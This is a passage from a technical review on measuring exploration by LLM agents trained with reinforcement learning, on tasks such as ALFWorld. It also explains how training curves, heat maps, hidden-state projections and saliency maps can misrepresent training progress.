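All three measures can describe one episode or the whole of training so far, and the two can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a kitchen has four cupboards. One agent opens one cupboard at random in each episode, and a second agent opens the same two every time. The first covers 25% of the cupboards per episode and the second covers 50%. After many episodes, though, the first has opened all four and the second is still at 50%. A group-relative algorithm learns by comparing episodes, and only the first agent's episodes differ in which cupboards were opened.

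Cumulative coverage counts every distinct state-action pair the agent has tried so far, so it can't fall. If the policy stops exploring, the curve goes flat.

### An episode with twelve repeats

The number of repeated observations in an episode limits how high or low its visitation entropy can be. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, prove that if $D$ of an episode's $L$ observations repeat an earlier one, then the agent has seen $L-D$ distinct observations and

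$$\log L-\frac{D+1}{L}\log(D+1)\ \le\ H_{\text{visit}}\ \le\ \log(L-D)$$

An episode with 20 observations, 12 of them repeats, has 8 distinct observations and a visitation entropy between 1.33 and 2.06 nats. The entropy is lowest when the agent sees one observation 13 times and the other seven once each, as it might if it kept repeating a command that fails. It is highest when the agent sees four observations three times and four twice. Equal numbers of visits would give 2.08 nats, but 20 isn't divisible by 8.

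These two episodes have identical coverage, but the first is about as varied as an even spread over 3.8 observations, and the second is about as varied as an even spread over 7.8. Visitation entropy also changes when the agent repeats an observation, while coverage stays at eight. In the first episode, entropy rises from 1.33 to 1.39 nats if the agent returns to one of the seven rare observations, and falls to 1.29 if it sees the common one a fourteenth time.

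### Full coverage with uneven visits

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), a study of conventional reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models, shows the difference between coverage and visitation entropy. The agents explore without a task by choosing goals that are both rarely visited and within reach. The tests include three grid worlds with isolated rooms, a room that the agent can't leave, and a narrow passage. Every method compared reached perfect coverage of these grids, but their visitation entropies differed substantially. In the grid with the narrow passage, the visits of two competing methods clustered near one corner.

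Two agents can both cover all four rooms of an environment and still differ greatly in the entropy of their visits. An agent that visits each room 25 times has the maximum entropy, while one that visits the first room 97 times and each of the others once has 12% of the maximum.

However, uneven visits aren't necessarily a fault. In one of Yang and colleagues' control tasks, an agent can reach the rare positions only by swinging a pendulum back and forth through the common ones to build momentum, and the agent's visitation entropy fell during training. An ALFWorld agent that has to put two objects in the same place must likewise go there twice.

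### What to divide by

Percentage coverage depends on which states are counted in the denominator. In the first example of an ALFWorld episode, the agent that heated the egg went to the fridge, the microwave and two countertops. The kitchen had at least 26 such places, including cabinets and drawers, so the agent covered at most about 15% of them. But if we count only the countertop with the eggs, the microwave and the countertop where the agent put the egg down, it covered 100%. The agent completed the task in ten commands, and opening thirteen drawers wouldn't have improved the episode.

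The list may also contain states that the agent can't reach. If a map has three isolated rooms of equal size and the agent starts in one, it can cover at most a third of the map in that episode, however well it explores.

Measuring coverage in a continuous space also requires choosing how large a region counts as one state. Yang and colleagues divide each dimension into 50 bins, which gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions. In eight dimensions, the same division would give about 39 trillion cells, and any run would cover practically none of them, so for their eight-dimensional task they estimate entropy from the distances between visited points.

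A plain count of distinct states needs no denominator, but it depends on episode length. An agent that takes 50 steps to fail has more chances to reach new states than one that succeeds in 10.

### When two states are the same

The simplest rule is to count two states as the same when the text of their observations matches exactly. Dupty and colleagues use this rule for ALFWorld, where the game builds its descriptions from fixed templates. They point out that free-form or noisy descriptions need another measure, such as the similarity of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A third option is a hand-written checklist of things to discover.

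Suppose an agent reads three observations: "Drawer 1 is open and empty", "There is nothing in drawer 1" and "Drawer 2 is open and empty". It has seen two drawers, but the count depends on the rule:

| Rule for sameness | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| Exact text | 3 |
| Embeddings, strict threshold | 3 |
| Embeddings, loose threshold | 1 |
| Checklist of drawers opened | 2 |

There may be no threshold that gives the right answer. The first and third sentences differ by a single digit, so a model could easily score them as more similar than the first and second. A checklist gets this case right but misses any discovery its writer didn't think of.

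Exact matching can also make errors, because different states can produce the same text. The rule can therefore penalise an agent for reaching a new state. Dupty and colleagues argue that it never penalises a genuinely new observation, but this is true only of the text. The egg agent visited the first countertop, found no eggs, and later returned with a hot egg. If the game described the countertop in the same words, the rule would count this necessary step as a repeat. Failed commands cause a similar problem because they all return "Nothing happens". The rule counts the first failure in an episode as new and every later one as a repeat, even if the agent was trying something different.

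In real data too, the same agent can seem much more repetitive by one measure than by another. Dupty and colleagues trained an agent with GiGPO and recorded 128 ALFWorld episodes. On average, 31.5% of its moves went to a place it had already visited, but only 16.7% of its steps produced an observation it had already read. The two rates have different denominators (moves and steps), and a place the agent revisits can produce a new observation, as a countertop does once the agent has taken something from it.

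Many studies apply a cut-off to such counts. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classifies an ALFWorld or ScienceWorld attempt as redundant exploration if it contains at least eight redundant revisits or the agent examines one object at least five times. The revisit cut-off is the same for all episode lengths, so eight revisits in a long episode meet it but seven in a short episode do not.

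In some environments, none of these rules helps much. Yang and colleagues note that with camera images, nearly every observation is unique. Counts are then almost equal everywhere and no longer indicate what is new.

### Penalising repeated observations

Dupty and colleagues turned coverage into a training signal. Whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one from the same episode, the agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success. Over an episode the penalty adds up to

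$$-\frac{R_{\text{success}}}{40}\,D$$

so the example with 12 repeats would cost 30% of a success. For episodes of equal length, a smaller penalty means more distinct observations. The agent earns nothing for novelty itself, which limits the temptation to wander. The size of the penalty needed some care. At 1/10 of the success reward training became unstable, and at 1/100 the agent did no better than without a penalty.

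To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld with the same settings, random seed and games, one with the penalty and one without. They used PPO, not a group-relative method, and ran each setting once. After 100 training steps they tested both agents on 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones. The table shows results without and then with the penalty:

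| Measure | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated observations | 59.3 → 37.0% | 61.8 → 36.6% |
| Moves to places already visited | 68.6 → 41.3% | 68.7 → 42.3% |
| Different places visited | 4.7 → 6.2 | 4.9 → 6.9 |
| Agent saw the target object | 76.6 → 87.5% | 64.8 → 85.9% |
| Success | 39.1 → 57.8% | 34.4 → 52.3% |

The penalty directly rewards fewer repeats, so the last two rows are the better evidence. Wider search explains only part of the gain in success. In familiar rooms, when the agent saw the target, it succeeded in 51% of episodes without the penalty and 66% with it. After its first invalid command, the penalised agent also made fewer than half as many further invalid commands as the other agent, which left it more steps to finish the task.

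The order of events during training fits the idea that exploration came first. These figures are averages over the ten steps before each check, again without and then with the penalty:

| Measure | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated observations | 69.6 → 63.2% | 66.1 → 51.5% | 56.9 → 40.7% |
| Distinct observations per episode | 14.5 → 17.6 | 14.7 → 21.6 | 15.1 → 18.8 |
| Distinct states since training began | 28,300 → 30,400 | 50,400 → 65,700 | 84,900 → 116,000 |
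| Steps per episode | 47.1 → 47.3 | 44.8 → 44.8 | 38.5 → 35.2 |
| Success in training | 11.4 → 11.4% | 21.3 → 20.7% | 41.9 → 49.3% |

By step 50, the penalised agent had seen 30% more distinct states but was succeeding no more often in training. Its success rate was higher only in the second half of the run. With one run per setting, coverage may have risen before success by coincidence.

Between steps 50 and 100, the penalised agent's distinct observations per episode fell from 21.6 to 18.8. Over the same period, the agent succeeded more often, which ended its episodes sooner, and its share of repeated observations kept falling. The drop in distinct observations is therefore not enough to show that exploration was fading.

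After 300 training steps, the method reached 94.0% on ALFWorld and 78.3% on WebShop, compared with published GiGPO scores of 86.7% and 65.0%. Reduced repetition is a plausible reason for the higher score on ALFWorld but a weaker one on WebShop, where 40.8% of actions were repetitive, only slightly below the 43.3% that Dupty and colleagues measured for GiGPO.

They also found that 72% of observations in GiGPO's failed ALFWorld episodes in familiar rooms were repeats, compared with 27% in their own agent's failures. The comparison is useful because it distinguishes an agent stuck in a loop from one that runs out of time while still searching. But it involves only 14 failures for GiGPO (89.1% success rate) and 6 for their agent (95.3%).

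The penalty might not work the same way under GRPO. In a group where every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the penalties, as it magnified Wang's prediction reward. This would favour the least repetitive failures, which might help a stuck agent or might teach it to wander around the house without completing the task.

### Coverage without a task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents no task to complete. They placed the agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft (a game about gathering materials and combining them by hidden recipes) and asked them to learn as much as possible about the environment in at most 100 steps. An agent could stop earlier if it judged that it had explored enough.

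Their measure, *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage*, is the share of a list of discoverable facts that the agent has verified. A program extracts the list from the game's internal state, removes duplicates and filters it for relevance. The list has three kinds of entry:

- **Locations** count once the agent receives the description of the place.
- **Objects** count once they appear in an observation after the agent interacts with or examines something.
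- **Affordances**, the actions that a thing permits, count once the agent carries them out successfully.

The measure therefore mixes state coverage with state-action coverage. It doesn't need a second model as a judge but needs access to the game's internals.

Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints, averaged over the three games, and GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%. The small open models covered 22 to 31%, and GRPO training on ordinary tasks lowered their coverage further while it greatly raised their success on those tasks:

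| Model | Checkpoint coverage, before and after GRPO | Task success, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 → 12.6% | 24.9 → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 → 18.8% | 23.4 → 73.9% |

Much of this fall in coverage seems to come from agents stopping early. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B took an average of 63 steps before training and 7 afterwards, and Qwen3-4B went from 88 to 43. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B took more steps after training than before, and its coverage hardly changed (35.5% against 32.8%). In one bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks read the opening description and wrote "done" without exploring.

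### Is low coverage a fault?

Low state-action coverage without a task is weak evidence that a policy has stopped exploring during tasks, because an agent that stops immediately when it has no task may still search properly when it has one. Training rewarded these models for completing tasks, not for exploring, and their task success roughly tripled while their coverage fell.

The behaviour of the same kind of agent during tasks is more informative. In failed attempts, 63.4% of the task-trained agent's actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. In one 100-step attempt, it had to cool a mug it was holding but wasn't standing at the fridge. It sent the same cooling command at each of the last five steps, and each time the game returned a message that nothing happened.

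Ye and colleagues then tested whether rewarding exploration would help. They mixed two kinds of attempt in each GRPO batch, one with a task and a reward for completing it, the other with no task and checkpoint coverage as the reward. Coverage can take many values, so a group of exploring attempts is less likely to earn identical rewards than a group with only success or failure. The table gives ALFWorld success rates for Qwen3-4B with the same training budget throughout. In the last column, the agent first explored the room without a task and wrote a summary, which it could then use during the task:

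| Task attempts : exploration attempts | Straight to the task | After exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 10 : 1 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| 5 : 1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| 1 : 3 | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |

Replacing a sixth of the task attempts in training with exploration raised the success rate by 5.9 points, even when the agent went straight to the task. The agent trained only on tasks therefore fell short of what the same model could achieve with the same amount of training. It is less certain that this agent was stuck, because Ye and colleagues didn't test whether longer training on tasks alone would have closed the gap. In failed attempts after mixed training, 24.9% of actions were repeated, and the agent recovered from 20.1% of its errors.

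Exploration can also help when the environment changes. The researchers altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent has to do before an action works (a container might now start closed), or adding similar-looking distractors. The task-only agent's success dropped substantially. Success dropped less for the agent with mixed training, and least when that agent could explore first.

More coverage didn't always help, though. Ye and colleagues had various models explore, then gave their summaries to the same untrained Qwen3-4B agent. Claude Opus 4.5's summaries raised the agent's average success by 8.6 points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0, but the open models' summaries lowered it. Higher coverage didn't mean less harm among the weak explorers either. Qwen3-4B's own summaries lowered the agent's success by 2.2 points at 28.5% coverage, but by only 0.8 points after GRPO had cut the explorer's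 coverage to 18.8%.

### Fewer states, more of them useful

An agent may search few places because it guesses well where the target is. Dupty and colleagues compared their two fully trained agents on the episodes where both found the target. The GiGPO agent had searched 2.3 places beforehand and the penalised agent 3.2. The penalised agent therefore explored more as measured by coverage, although it was less efficient at finding the same objects.

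Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, therefore measure what share of the visited states was useful. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of distinct states that an agent visits over many attempts, and $\mathcal{U}^+$ contains those that lie on at least one successful attempt, the *successful-path coverage ratio* is

$$\rho=\frac{|\mathcal{U}^+|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

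They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their method, SPA, which first trains the model to describe the current state of a game and predict the next one. SPA replaces the model's own descriptions with the true states during this stage, and reinforcement learning follows. The agents trained with SPA succeeded more often and visited fewer states:

| Game | Distinct states visited | Ratio | States on a successful path |
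|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 40 → 25 | 0.125 → 0.480 | 5 → 12 |
| FrozenLake | 32 → 23 | 0.281 → 0.783 | 9 → 18 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Total coverage fell by more than a quarter in both games, while the number of useful states at least doubled. The agents' sequences of actions also became more varied, so they hadn't just memorised one route. Chen and colleagues describe the change as an increase in the usefulness of exploration rather than its amount.

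However, the ratio depends partly on success, because a state counts as useful only if some attempt that passed through it succeeded. An agent that succeeds more often will therefore tend to score higher even if it explores no better. An agent that always repeats one successful route has the maximum ratio of 1, while an agent that comes within one move of solving every puzzle, without solving any, has a ratio of 0. Reporting the number of useful states alongside the ratio would reveal how little the first agent explores, but it wouldn't help with the second, whose count is also 0. The evidence also comes mostly from PPO, with single runs of models with at most 3 billion parameters.

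### Failing to find and failing to use

An agent can fail because it never discovers what it needs or because it doesn't use what it discovers. Coverage alone doesn't distinguish these failures. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates them by measuring the most reward that could be earned from the agent's discoveries. Suppose the best possible reward is 10, the agent's discoveries would allow 8, and the agent earns 5. It lost 2 through incomplete exploration and 3 through poor use of what it found. The calculation requires knowing the best way to use any set of discoveries, which is feasible in small games but, as the paper acknowledges, a strong assumption.

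Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, work from the log of actions instead. Their agents move around a grid and see only the cell they are in and the directions open to them. Some cells contain subtasks with meaningless names, and a subtask may require others to be complete first. A subtask is *pending* if the agent knows where it is and has met its requirements. At each step, the situation determines which moves make sense:

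| Situation | Sensible targets | A bad move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No subtask is pending | neighbouring cells not yet visited | exploration error |
| The final goal is pending | the goal | exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are pending, no unvisited cells are known | the pending subtasks | exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are pending, unvisited cells are known | either | both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two targets, since each step brings it closer to one of them. The method therefore also keeps a *stale score* for the moves since the agent last made progress. The score is the number of loops the agent has closed, plus its uses of each connection between cells after the first two, plus its visits to each cell after the first two. When several targets are available,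 a move that raises this score is also an error. An agent that paces between two neighbouring cells gets its first error on the third crossing. One trip there and back is not an error, because even an efficient agent sometimes has to back out of a dead end.

Across 13 models, a linear fit on the logarithm of the exploration error explained about 95% of the variation in success rate, compared with under 1% for the exploitation error. The task's design probably explains much of this difference, because an agent can't complete subtasks it hasn't found, and it has few chances to make an exploitation error when no subtasks are pending.

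Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time on this task, although Claude had lower coverage. From about halfway through an episode, Gemini kept entering unvisited cells on its way to a target, while Claude tended to go through cells it had already visited, even when a route through new ones was equally short.

Some apparent failures of exploration were caused by poor memory. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and the subtasks so far, its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. JafariRaviz and colleagues also found that periodic summaries of the interaction improved exploration. An ALFWorld agent whose prompt contains only its last two observations may return to a drawer because it has no record of having opened it, and making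 its policy more random wouldn't fix that.

The error rates are better for describing one agent than for ranking several, because each rate is a share of the steps where that kind of error was possible, and the number of such steps depends on the agent's route. Before it had the record, GPT-4.1 had a higher exploration error rate than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.297 against 0.172) but still succeeded more often. Names also affect the results. In a small pasta-cooking version of the task, meaningful names raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45% but left Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's at 25%. The method also needs a full list of cells and requirements to decide which moves were sensible. A game's internal state can provide this list, but a live website usually can't.

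## What training curves, heat maps and projections can hide

A curve of average reward doesn't show how many groups GRPO can learn from. Suppose two training runs both stay at an average reward of 0.5 for 200 updates. In run A, the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half, so all the attempts in each group earn the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. In run B, the agent succeeds half the time at every task. More than 99% of its groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so nearly every group contributes to the update.

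The roughness of the curves can also mislead. Suppose each batch contains 16 random tasks with eight attempts at each. Run A's average depends on how many of the 16 tasks the agent can do, so it varies between batches, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Run B averages 128 independent attempts, so its standard deviation is only 0.044. Run A therefore has the rougher curve, even though it has no learning signal. On a fixed set of test tasks, run A's curve would be flat, while run B's would still fluctuate.

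A histogram of success rates by task would distinguish the runs, with spikes at 0 and 1 for run A and a single cluster around 0.5 for run B. The average standard deviation of rewards within a group would also distinguish them, at 0 for run A and about 0.46 for run B. Von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide for practitioners, calls this standard deviation the most important metric for GRPO, but luck alone can keep it high.

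### Why the loss curve doesn't measure progress

In supervised training, the loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers, so a falling loss usually means progress. The GRPO loss is the objective $J(\theta)$ with its sign reversed. At the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1, so each rollout contributes exactly its advantage:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{k=1}^{|\tau_i|}A_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=0$$

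With one update per batch and no reference penalty, the logged loss is zero throughout training, whether the agent succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. The gradient isn't zero, because it depends on how the probability ratios between the new and old policies would change with the model's parameters.

Other settings can give the loss a trend that has little to do with success. With a reference penalty, the loss at the start of an update equals $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model, which tends to grow as the agent learns. When every token has equal weight, as in DAPO, the loss depends on the length of the attempts. Suppose four successes of 100 tokens have an advantage of +1 and four failures of 300 tokens have −1. The average advantage per token is (400 − 1,200)/1,600 = −0.5, so the loss is +0.5. If the failures shrink to 100 tokens, the loss falls to zero even though the success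 rate hasn't changed.

von Csefalvay advises practitioners to ignore the trend and look only for sudden jumps. One of his arguments doesn't fit standard GRPO, though. He says the loss can fall because similar, mediocre answers have smaller advantages, but division by the standard deviation keeps the advantages at the same scale until the rewards are exactly equal.

A rising reward curve can also hide a decline in one part of the reward. Suppose half the reward is for correct formatting and half for a correct answer. If formatting improves from 20% to 100% while accuracy drops from 30% to 20%, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.60. Plotting each part separately, as von Csefalvay recommends, would reveal the drop in accuracy.

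### How averages and axes create or hide a plateau

An average over tasks can rise while the agent stays stuck on some of them. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, compared GRPO with ten methods that add guidance from a copy of the model with access to extra information during training. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters in four environments, once per setting, or 132 runs in total. The table shows ALFWorld success rates for the smallest model. Skill-SD is one of the ten methods.

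| Task | Before training | GRPO | Skill-SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 16.4% | 36.8% | 69.3% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 23.1% | 64.4% | 59.6% |
| Clean | 0.9% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Heat | 1.6% | 13.3% | 93.8% |
| Cool | 1.5% | 33.5% | 71.5% |
| Move two objects | 2.6% | 33.9% | 66.7% |
| Overall | 7.3% | 28.5% | 74.3% |

GRPO nearly quadrupled the overall success rate, but the agent didn't complete any cleaning tasks in eight rounds of testing. The model was capable of learning these tasks, since it succeeded at them 86% of the time after training with Skill-SD.

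A model's parameters can keep changing while its average score stays flat. On ScienceWorld, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 out of 100 at every check from step 10 to step 100, under GRPO and seven of the other methods. GRPO's gradients were nonzero throughout. Two of the remaining methods reached about 14 points with the same model, so it could score higher than 0.83. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the updates changed action probabilities but that the agent rarely discovered anything better.

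Smoothing makes a noisy reward curve easier to read, but it can hide a collapse. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) plots reward as a 15-step moving average. If the reward dropped from 0.8 to 0 for five steps and then returned to 0.8, that average would never fall below 0.53. If the reward oscillated with a period of 15 steps, the average would be flat, and the plot would show a plateau that never occurred.

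A table of final scores hides even more. In one of Zhong and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with AgentOPSD reached 60.0% at step 35, scored at most 4.3% at all six checks from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79.3%.

Training curves also depend on how the agent selects tokens during testing. One 2-billion-parameter search agent scored 1.3% at its last checkpoint when it always chose the most likely token, and 33.2% when it sampled at a temperature of 0.4. A curve based on always choosing the most likely token would show a collapse that would not appear with sampling.

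Changes in episode length can distort a training curve plotted against environment steps. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that episodes in ALFWorld and WebShop often get shorter as success improves. Suppose they average 50 steps over the first 100 updates and 10 steps over the next 100. The second 100 updates then take up a sixth of the plot's width, and a long plateau there looks brief. Changing the maximum episode length can also move the curve, even if the policy stays the same. If the limit rises from 30 steps to 50, attempts that need 31 to 50 steps to succeed no longer count as failures.

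Plotting training curves against hours instead of updates can reverse a ranking. Averaged over the three model sizes, AgentOPSD reached 68.1% on ALFWorld after 100 updates, while GRPO reached 58.1%. But in the time GRPO took to complete its 100 updates, AgentOPSD had reached only 37.6%.

### Seeds and error bands

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random choices, including which tasks come up and which actions the agent samples. Researchers have known for years that changing only the seed can greatly change the result of conventional reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood's *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Henderson and colleagues (2018) among the work on this sensitivity. It also discusses two tools from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021): a confidence interval for the average of the middle half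 of the scores, and a plot of the whole distribution of scores.

Tanaka and Mahmood point out that a confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the runs differ from one another as much as before. They ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, with small networks rather than language models. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs failed. A band of one standard deviation around the mean excluded the cluster of failures near zero, and the average curve followed a path that no individual run took.

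Averaging runs can create a false plateau. Suppose seven runs level off at 0.9 and three stay at 0. Their average is 0.63, and a band of one standard error extends from about 0.49 to 0.77, which contains none of the runs. Seven agents learned the task and three learned nothing, but the plot appears to show an agent that is stuck partway. Averaging can also hide plateaus. If each run is flat for a long time and then jumps, but the jumps come at different steps, the average climbs smoothly. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every run and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

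Few groups can afford 100 runs of a language model, and the evidence from three runs is mixed:

- *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on machine-learning tasks with three seeds, and success ranged only from 46.8% to 48.8%. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on programming problems and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion.
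- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three identical fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. The length and language of the model's reasoning barely differed, so the number of seeds a study needs depends on what it measures.

Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If a fifth of runs end in a frozen policy, three runs will include no such failure 51% of the time. *What Broke &amp; Why* accepts a single seed for some measurements whose variation can be bounded from within the run, but not for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning or a claim that training is stable.

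Repeated tests of one model measure a different kind of variation from repeated training runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on tests of 30 and 40 questions. On 30 questions, a model with 50% accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 9 points from chance alone. Zhong and colleagues' error bars come from repeated tests of one trained model and, as they acknowledge, don't show how much a second training run would differ. A paper's plots and tables may also use different runs. In *SGR-OPSD* (2026), the main table averages three seeds, but the training curves come from one.

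### Predicting a run from its early curve

No recent study seems to have tested how accurately people read training plots. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave 11 language models the first fifth of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On the study's scale, repeating the last observed value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

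In forecasting the smooth loss curves of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the best model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On reinforcement learning curves, the best scores were 0.43 and 0.13. About a third of that gap came from the description and code, so a reader who sees only the plot is at a disadvantage. Using the forecasts to decide which reinforcement learning runs to continue worked no better than keeping the current leaders.

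Failures were even harder to predict. The researchers mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 healthy ones and allowed the monitors one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Excluding a rule based on a quantity that had helped define 38 of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of them. A frozen policy might be harder still to catch, because its curve can look the same as that of a run about to improve.

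### Heat maps of visits

A heat map shows how often an agent visited each place, usually with brighter colours for higher counts. The impression depends on the size of the bins. Suppose two agents each open drawers 100 times in a row of eight:

| Drawer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Agent B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

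With one bin per drawer, agent B has searched everywhere and agent A has missed half the drawers. With one bin for each neighbouring pair, agent A's counts are 25, 25, 25 and 25, and agent B's are 40, 40, 10 and 10, so agent A looks perfectly thorough and agent B looks lopsided. The ranking by visitation entropy also reverses, with agent B higher for small bins (2.7 bits against 2.0) and agent A higher for large ones (2.0 against 1.7). If an egg could be in any drawer, the small bins are the right choice, because agent A would never find an egg in drawer 2.

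Colour scales can also hide how an agent explores. Suppose an agent opened one cupboard 1,000 times and three others 10 times each. On a linear scale, the three cupboards have 1% of the maximum brightness and look as if the agent never opened them. On a logarithmic scale, with brightness proportional to $\log(1+N)$ for a cupboard opened $N$ times, they have 35%, and the agent appears to search quite widely even though it rarely opens them.

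A map of the whole run also hides the order of visits. An agent that explored for 50 updates and then repeated one route for 150 can have the same map as an agent that mixed exploration with that route throughout. Separate maps for early and late training, with the same bins and colour scale, would distinguish the two agents.

### Projections of hidden states

A language model represents its situation as a list of thousands of numbers, called its *hidden state*. To plot these states, researchers often compress them to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together, but they do not preserve distances in general.

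t-SNE first converts the distance $d_{ij}$ between points $i$ and $j$ into a probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The t-SNE algorithm converts distances between points into probabilities, using a separate scale $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page to match these probabilities as well as it can. If training moves all the hidden states ten times closer together, the algorithm makes each $\sigma_i$ ten times smaller, so the probabilities stay the same and the plot can too. A t-SNE plot can therefore miss the contraction that a researcher might expect from a narrowing policy.

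The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. Two distant points have a neighbour probability close to zero whether they are 50 or 500 units apart, so these probabilities barely constrain how far apart the algorithm draws them. UMAP starts from a graph of nearest neighbours and also rescales distances around each point. Its plots sometimes keep more of the overall arrangement, but cluster sizes and gaps still don't reliably reflect distances in the original data.

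Principal component analysis projects the points onto the two directions in which they vary most, without rescaling distances locally. Points that are far apart on the plot are also far apart in the original space, but points that overlap may differ in directions the plot omits. Plotting early and late checkpoints on the same axes makes them comparable. However, no projection of hidden states shows what the agent does, since two distant states can lead to the same command. Similarly, two clusters in a projection of whole trajectories may differ only in wording.

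### Slices of the reward landscape

Another kind of plot shows how reward changes when researchers alter the model's parameters. *RLVR Reward Landscape*, a draft case study, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to sort lists of names. At each saved checkpoint, the author tested a 21-by-21 grid of models altered along two random directions in parameter space. Increasingly, the models with high rewards were those that behaved most like the current checkpoint, and this pattern appeared within the first ten steps. The author suggests that GRPO quickly turns from broad exploration to local exploitation.

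A slice along two random directions can't establish that a policy has frozen, because it leaves out almost all the ways the model can change. A model with $n$ parameters can change in $n$ independent directions, and a random plane captures, on average, only $2/n$ of the squared length of any particular step. With 500 million parameters, the part of the step that lies in the plane is about 0.006% of the step's full length. If one specific change would greatly improve the agent, the slice would almost certainly miss it. Random changes tend to damage a trained network, so a policy that is still learning could appear on the same kind of peak as a frozen one.

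Each panel in the case study has its own colour scale, so the same colour can mean a different reward at step 0 and step 150. The picture also depends on how much the models are altered. On school arithmetic problems with all-or-nothing rewards, most of the altered models scored zero over the same range of changes. A slice through the current checkpoint and a better one would at least include a direction known to lead to a better model.

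### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers moved the gap, the highlighting did not consistently follow it. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour on their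 own. These agents worked from images, but the same mistake is easy to make with text. If a map highlights "fridge" in an agent's prompt, that doesn't show that the agent would search elsewhere if the word were missing.

### An interactive view of the groups

A training curve is more informative when each point links to the attempts behind it. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool with three connected views. The first shows metrics for the whole run as rings around a circle. Selecting a step opens its prompts and answers, with colours marking the tokens that the update reinforces or suppresses. Selecting a token shows the calculation behind its value.

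In one example, a 1-billion-parameter model gives the right answer, 17, in every attempt at an arithmetic problem. The reward is 1.00 but the advantage is zero, so the tokens have no colour. The objective for the whole step is −0.323, all of it from other prompts. The reward curve alone does not show that this problem contributed nothing to the objective.

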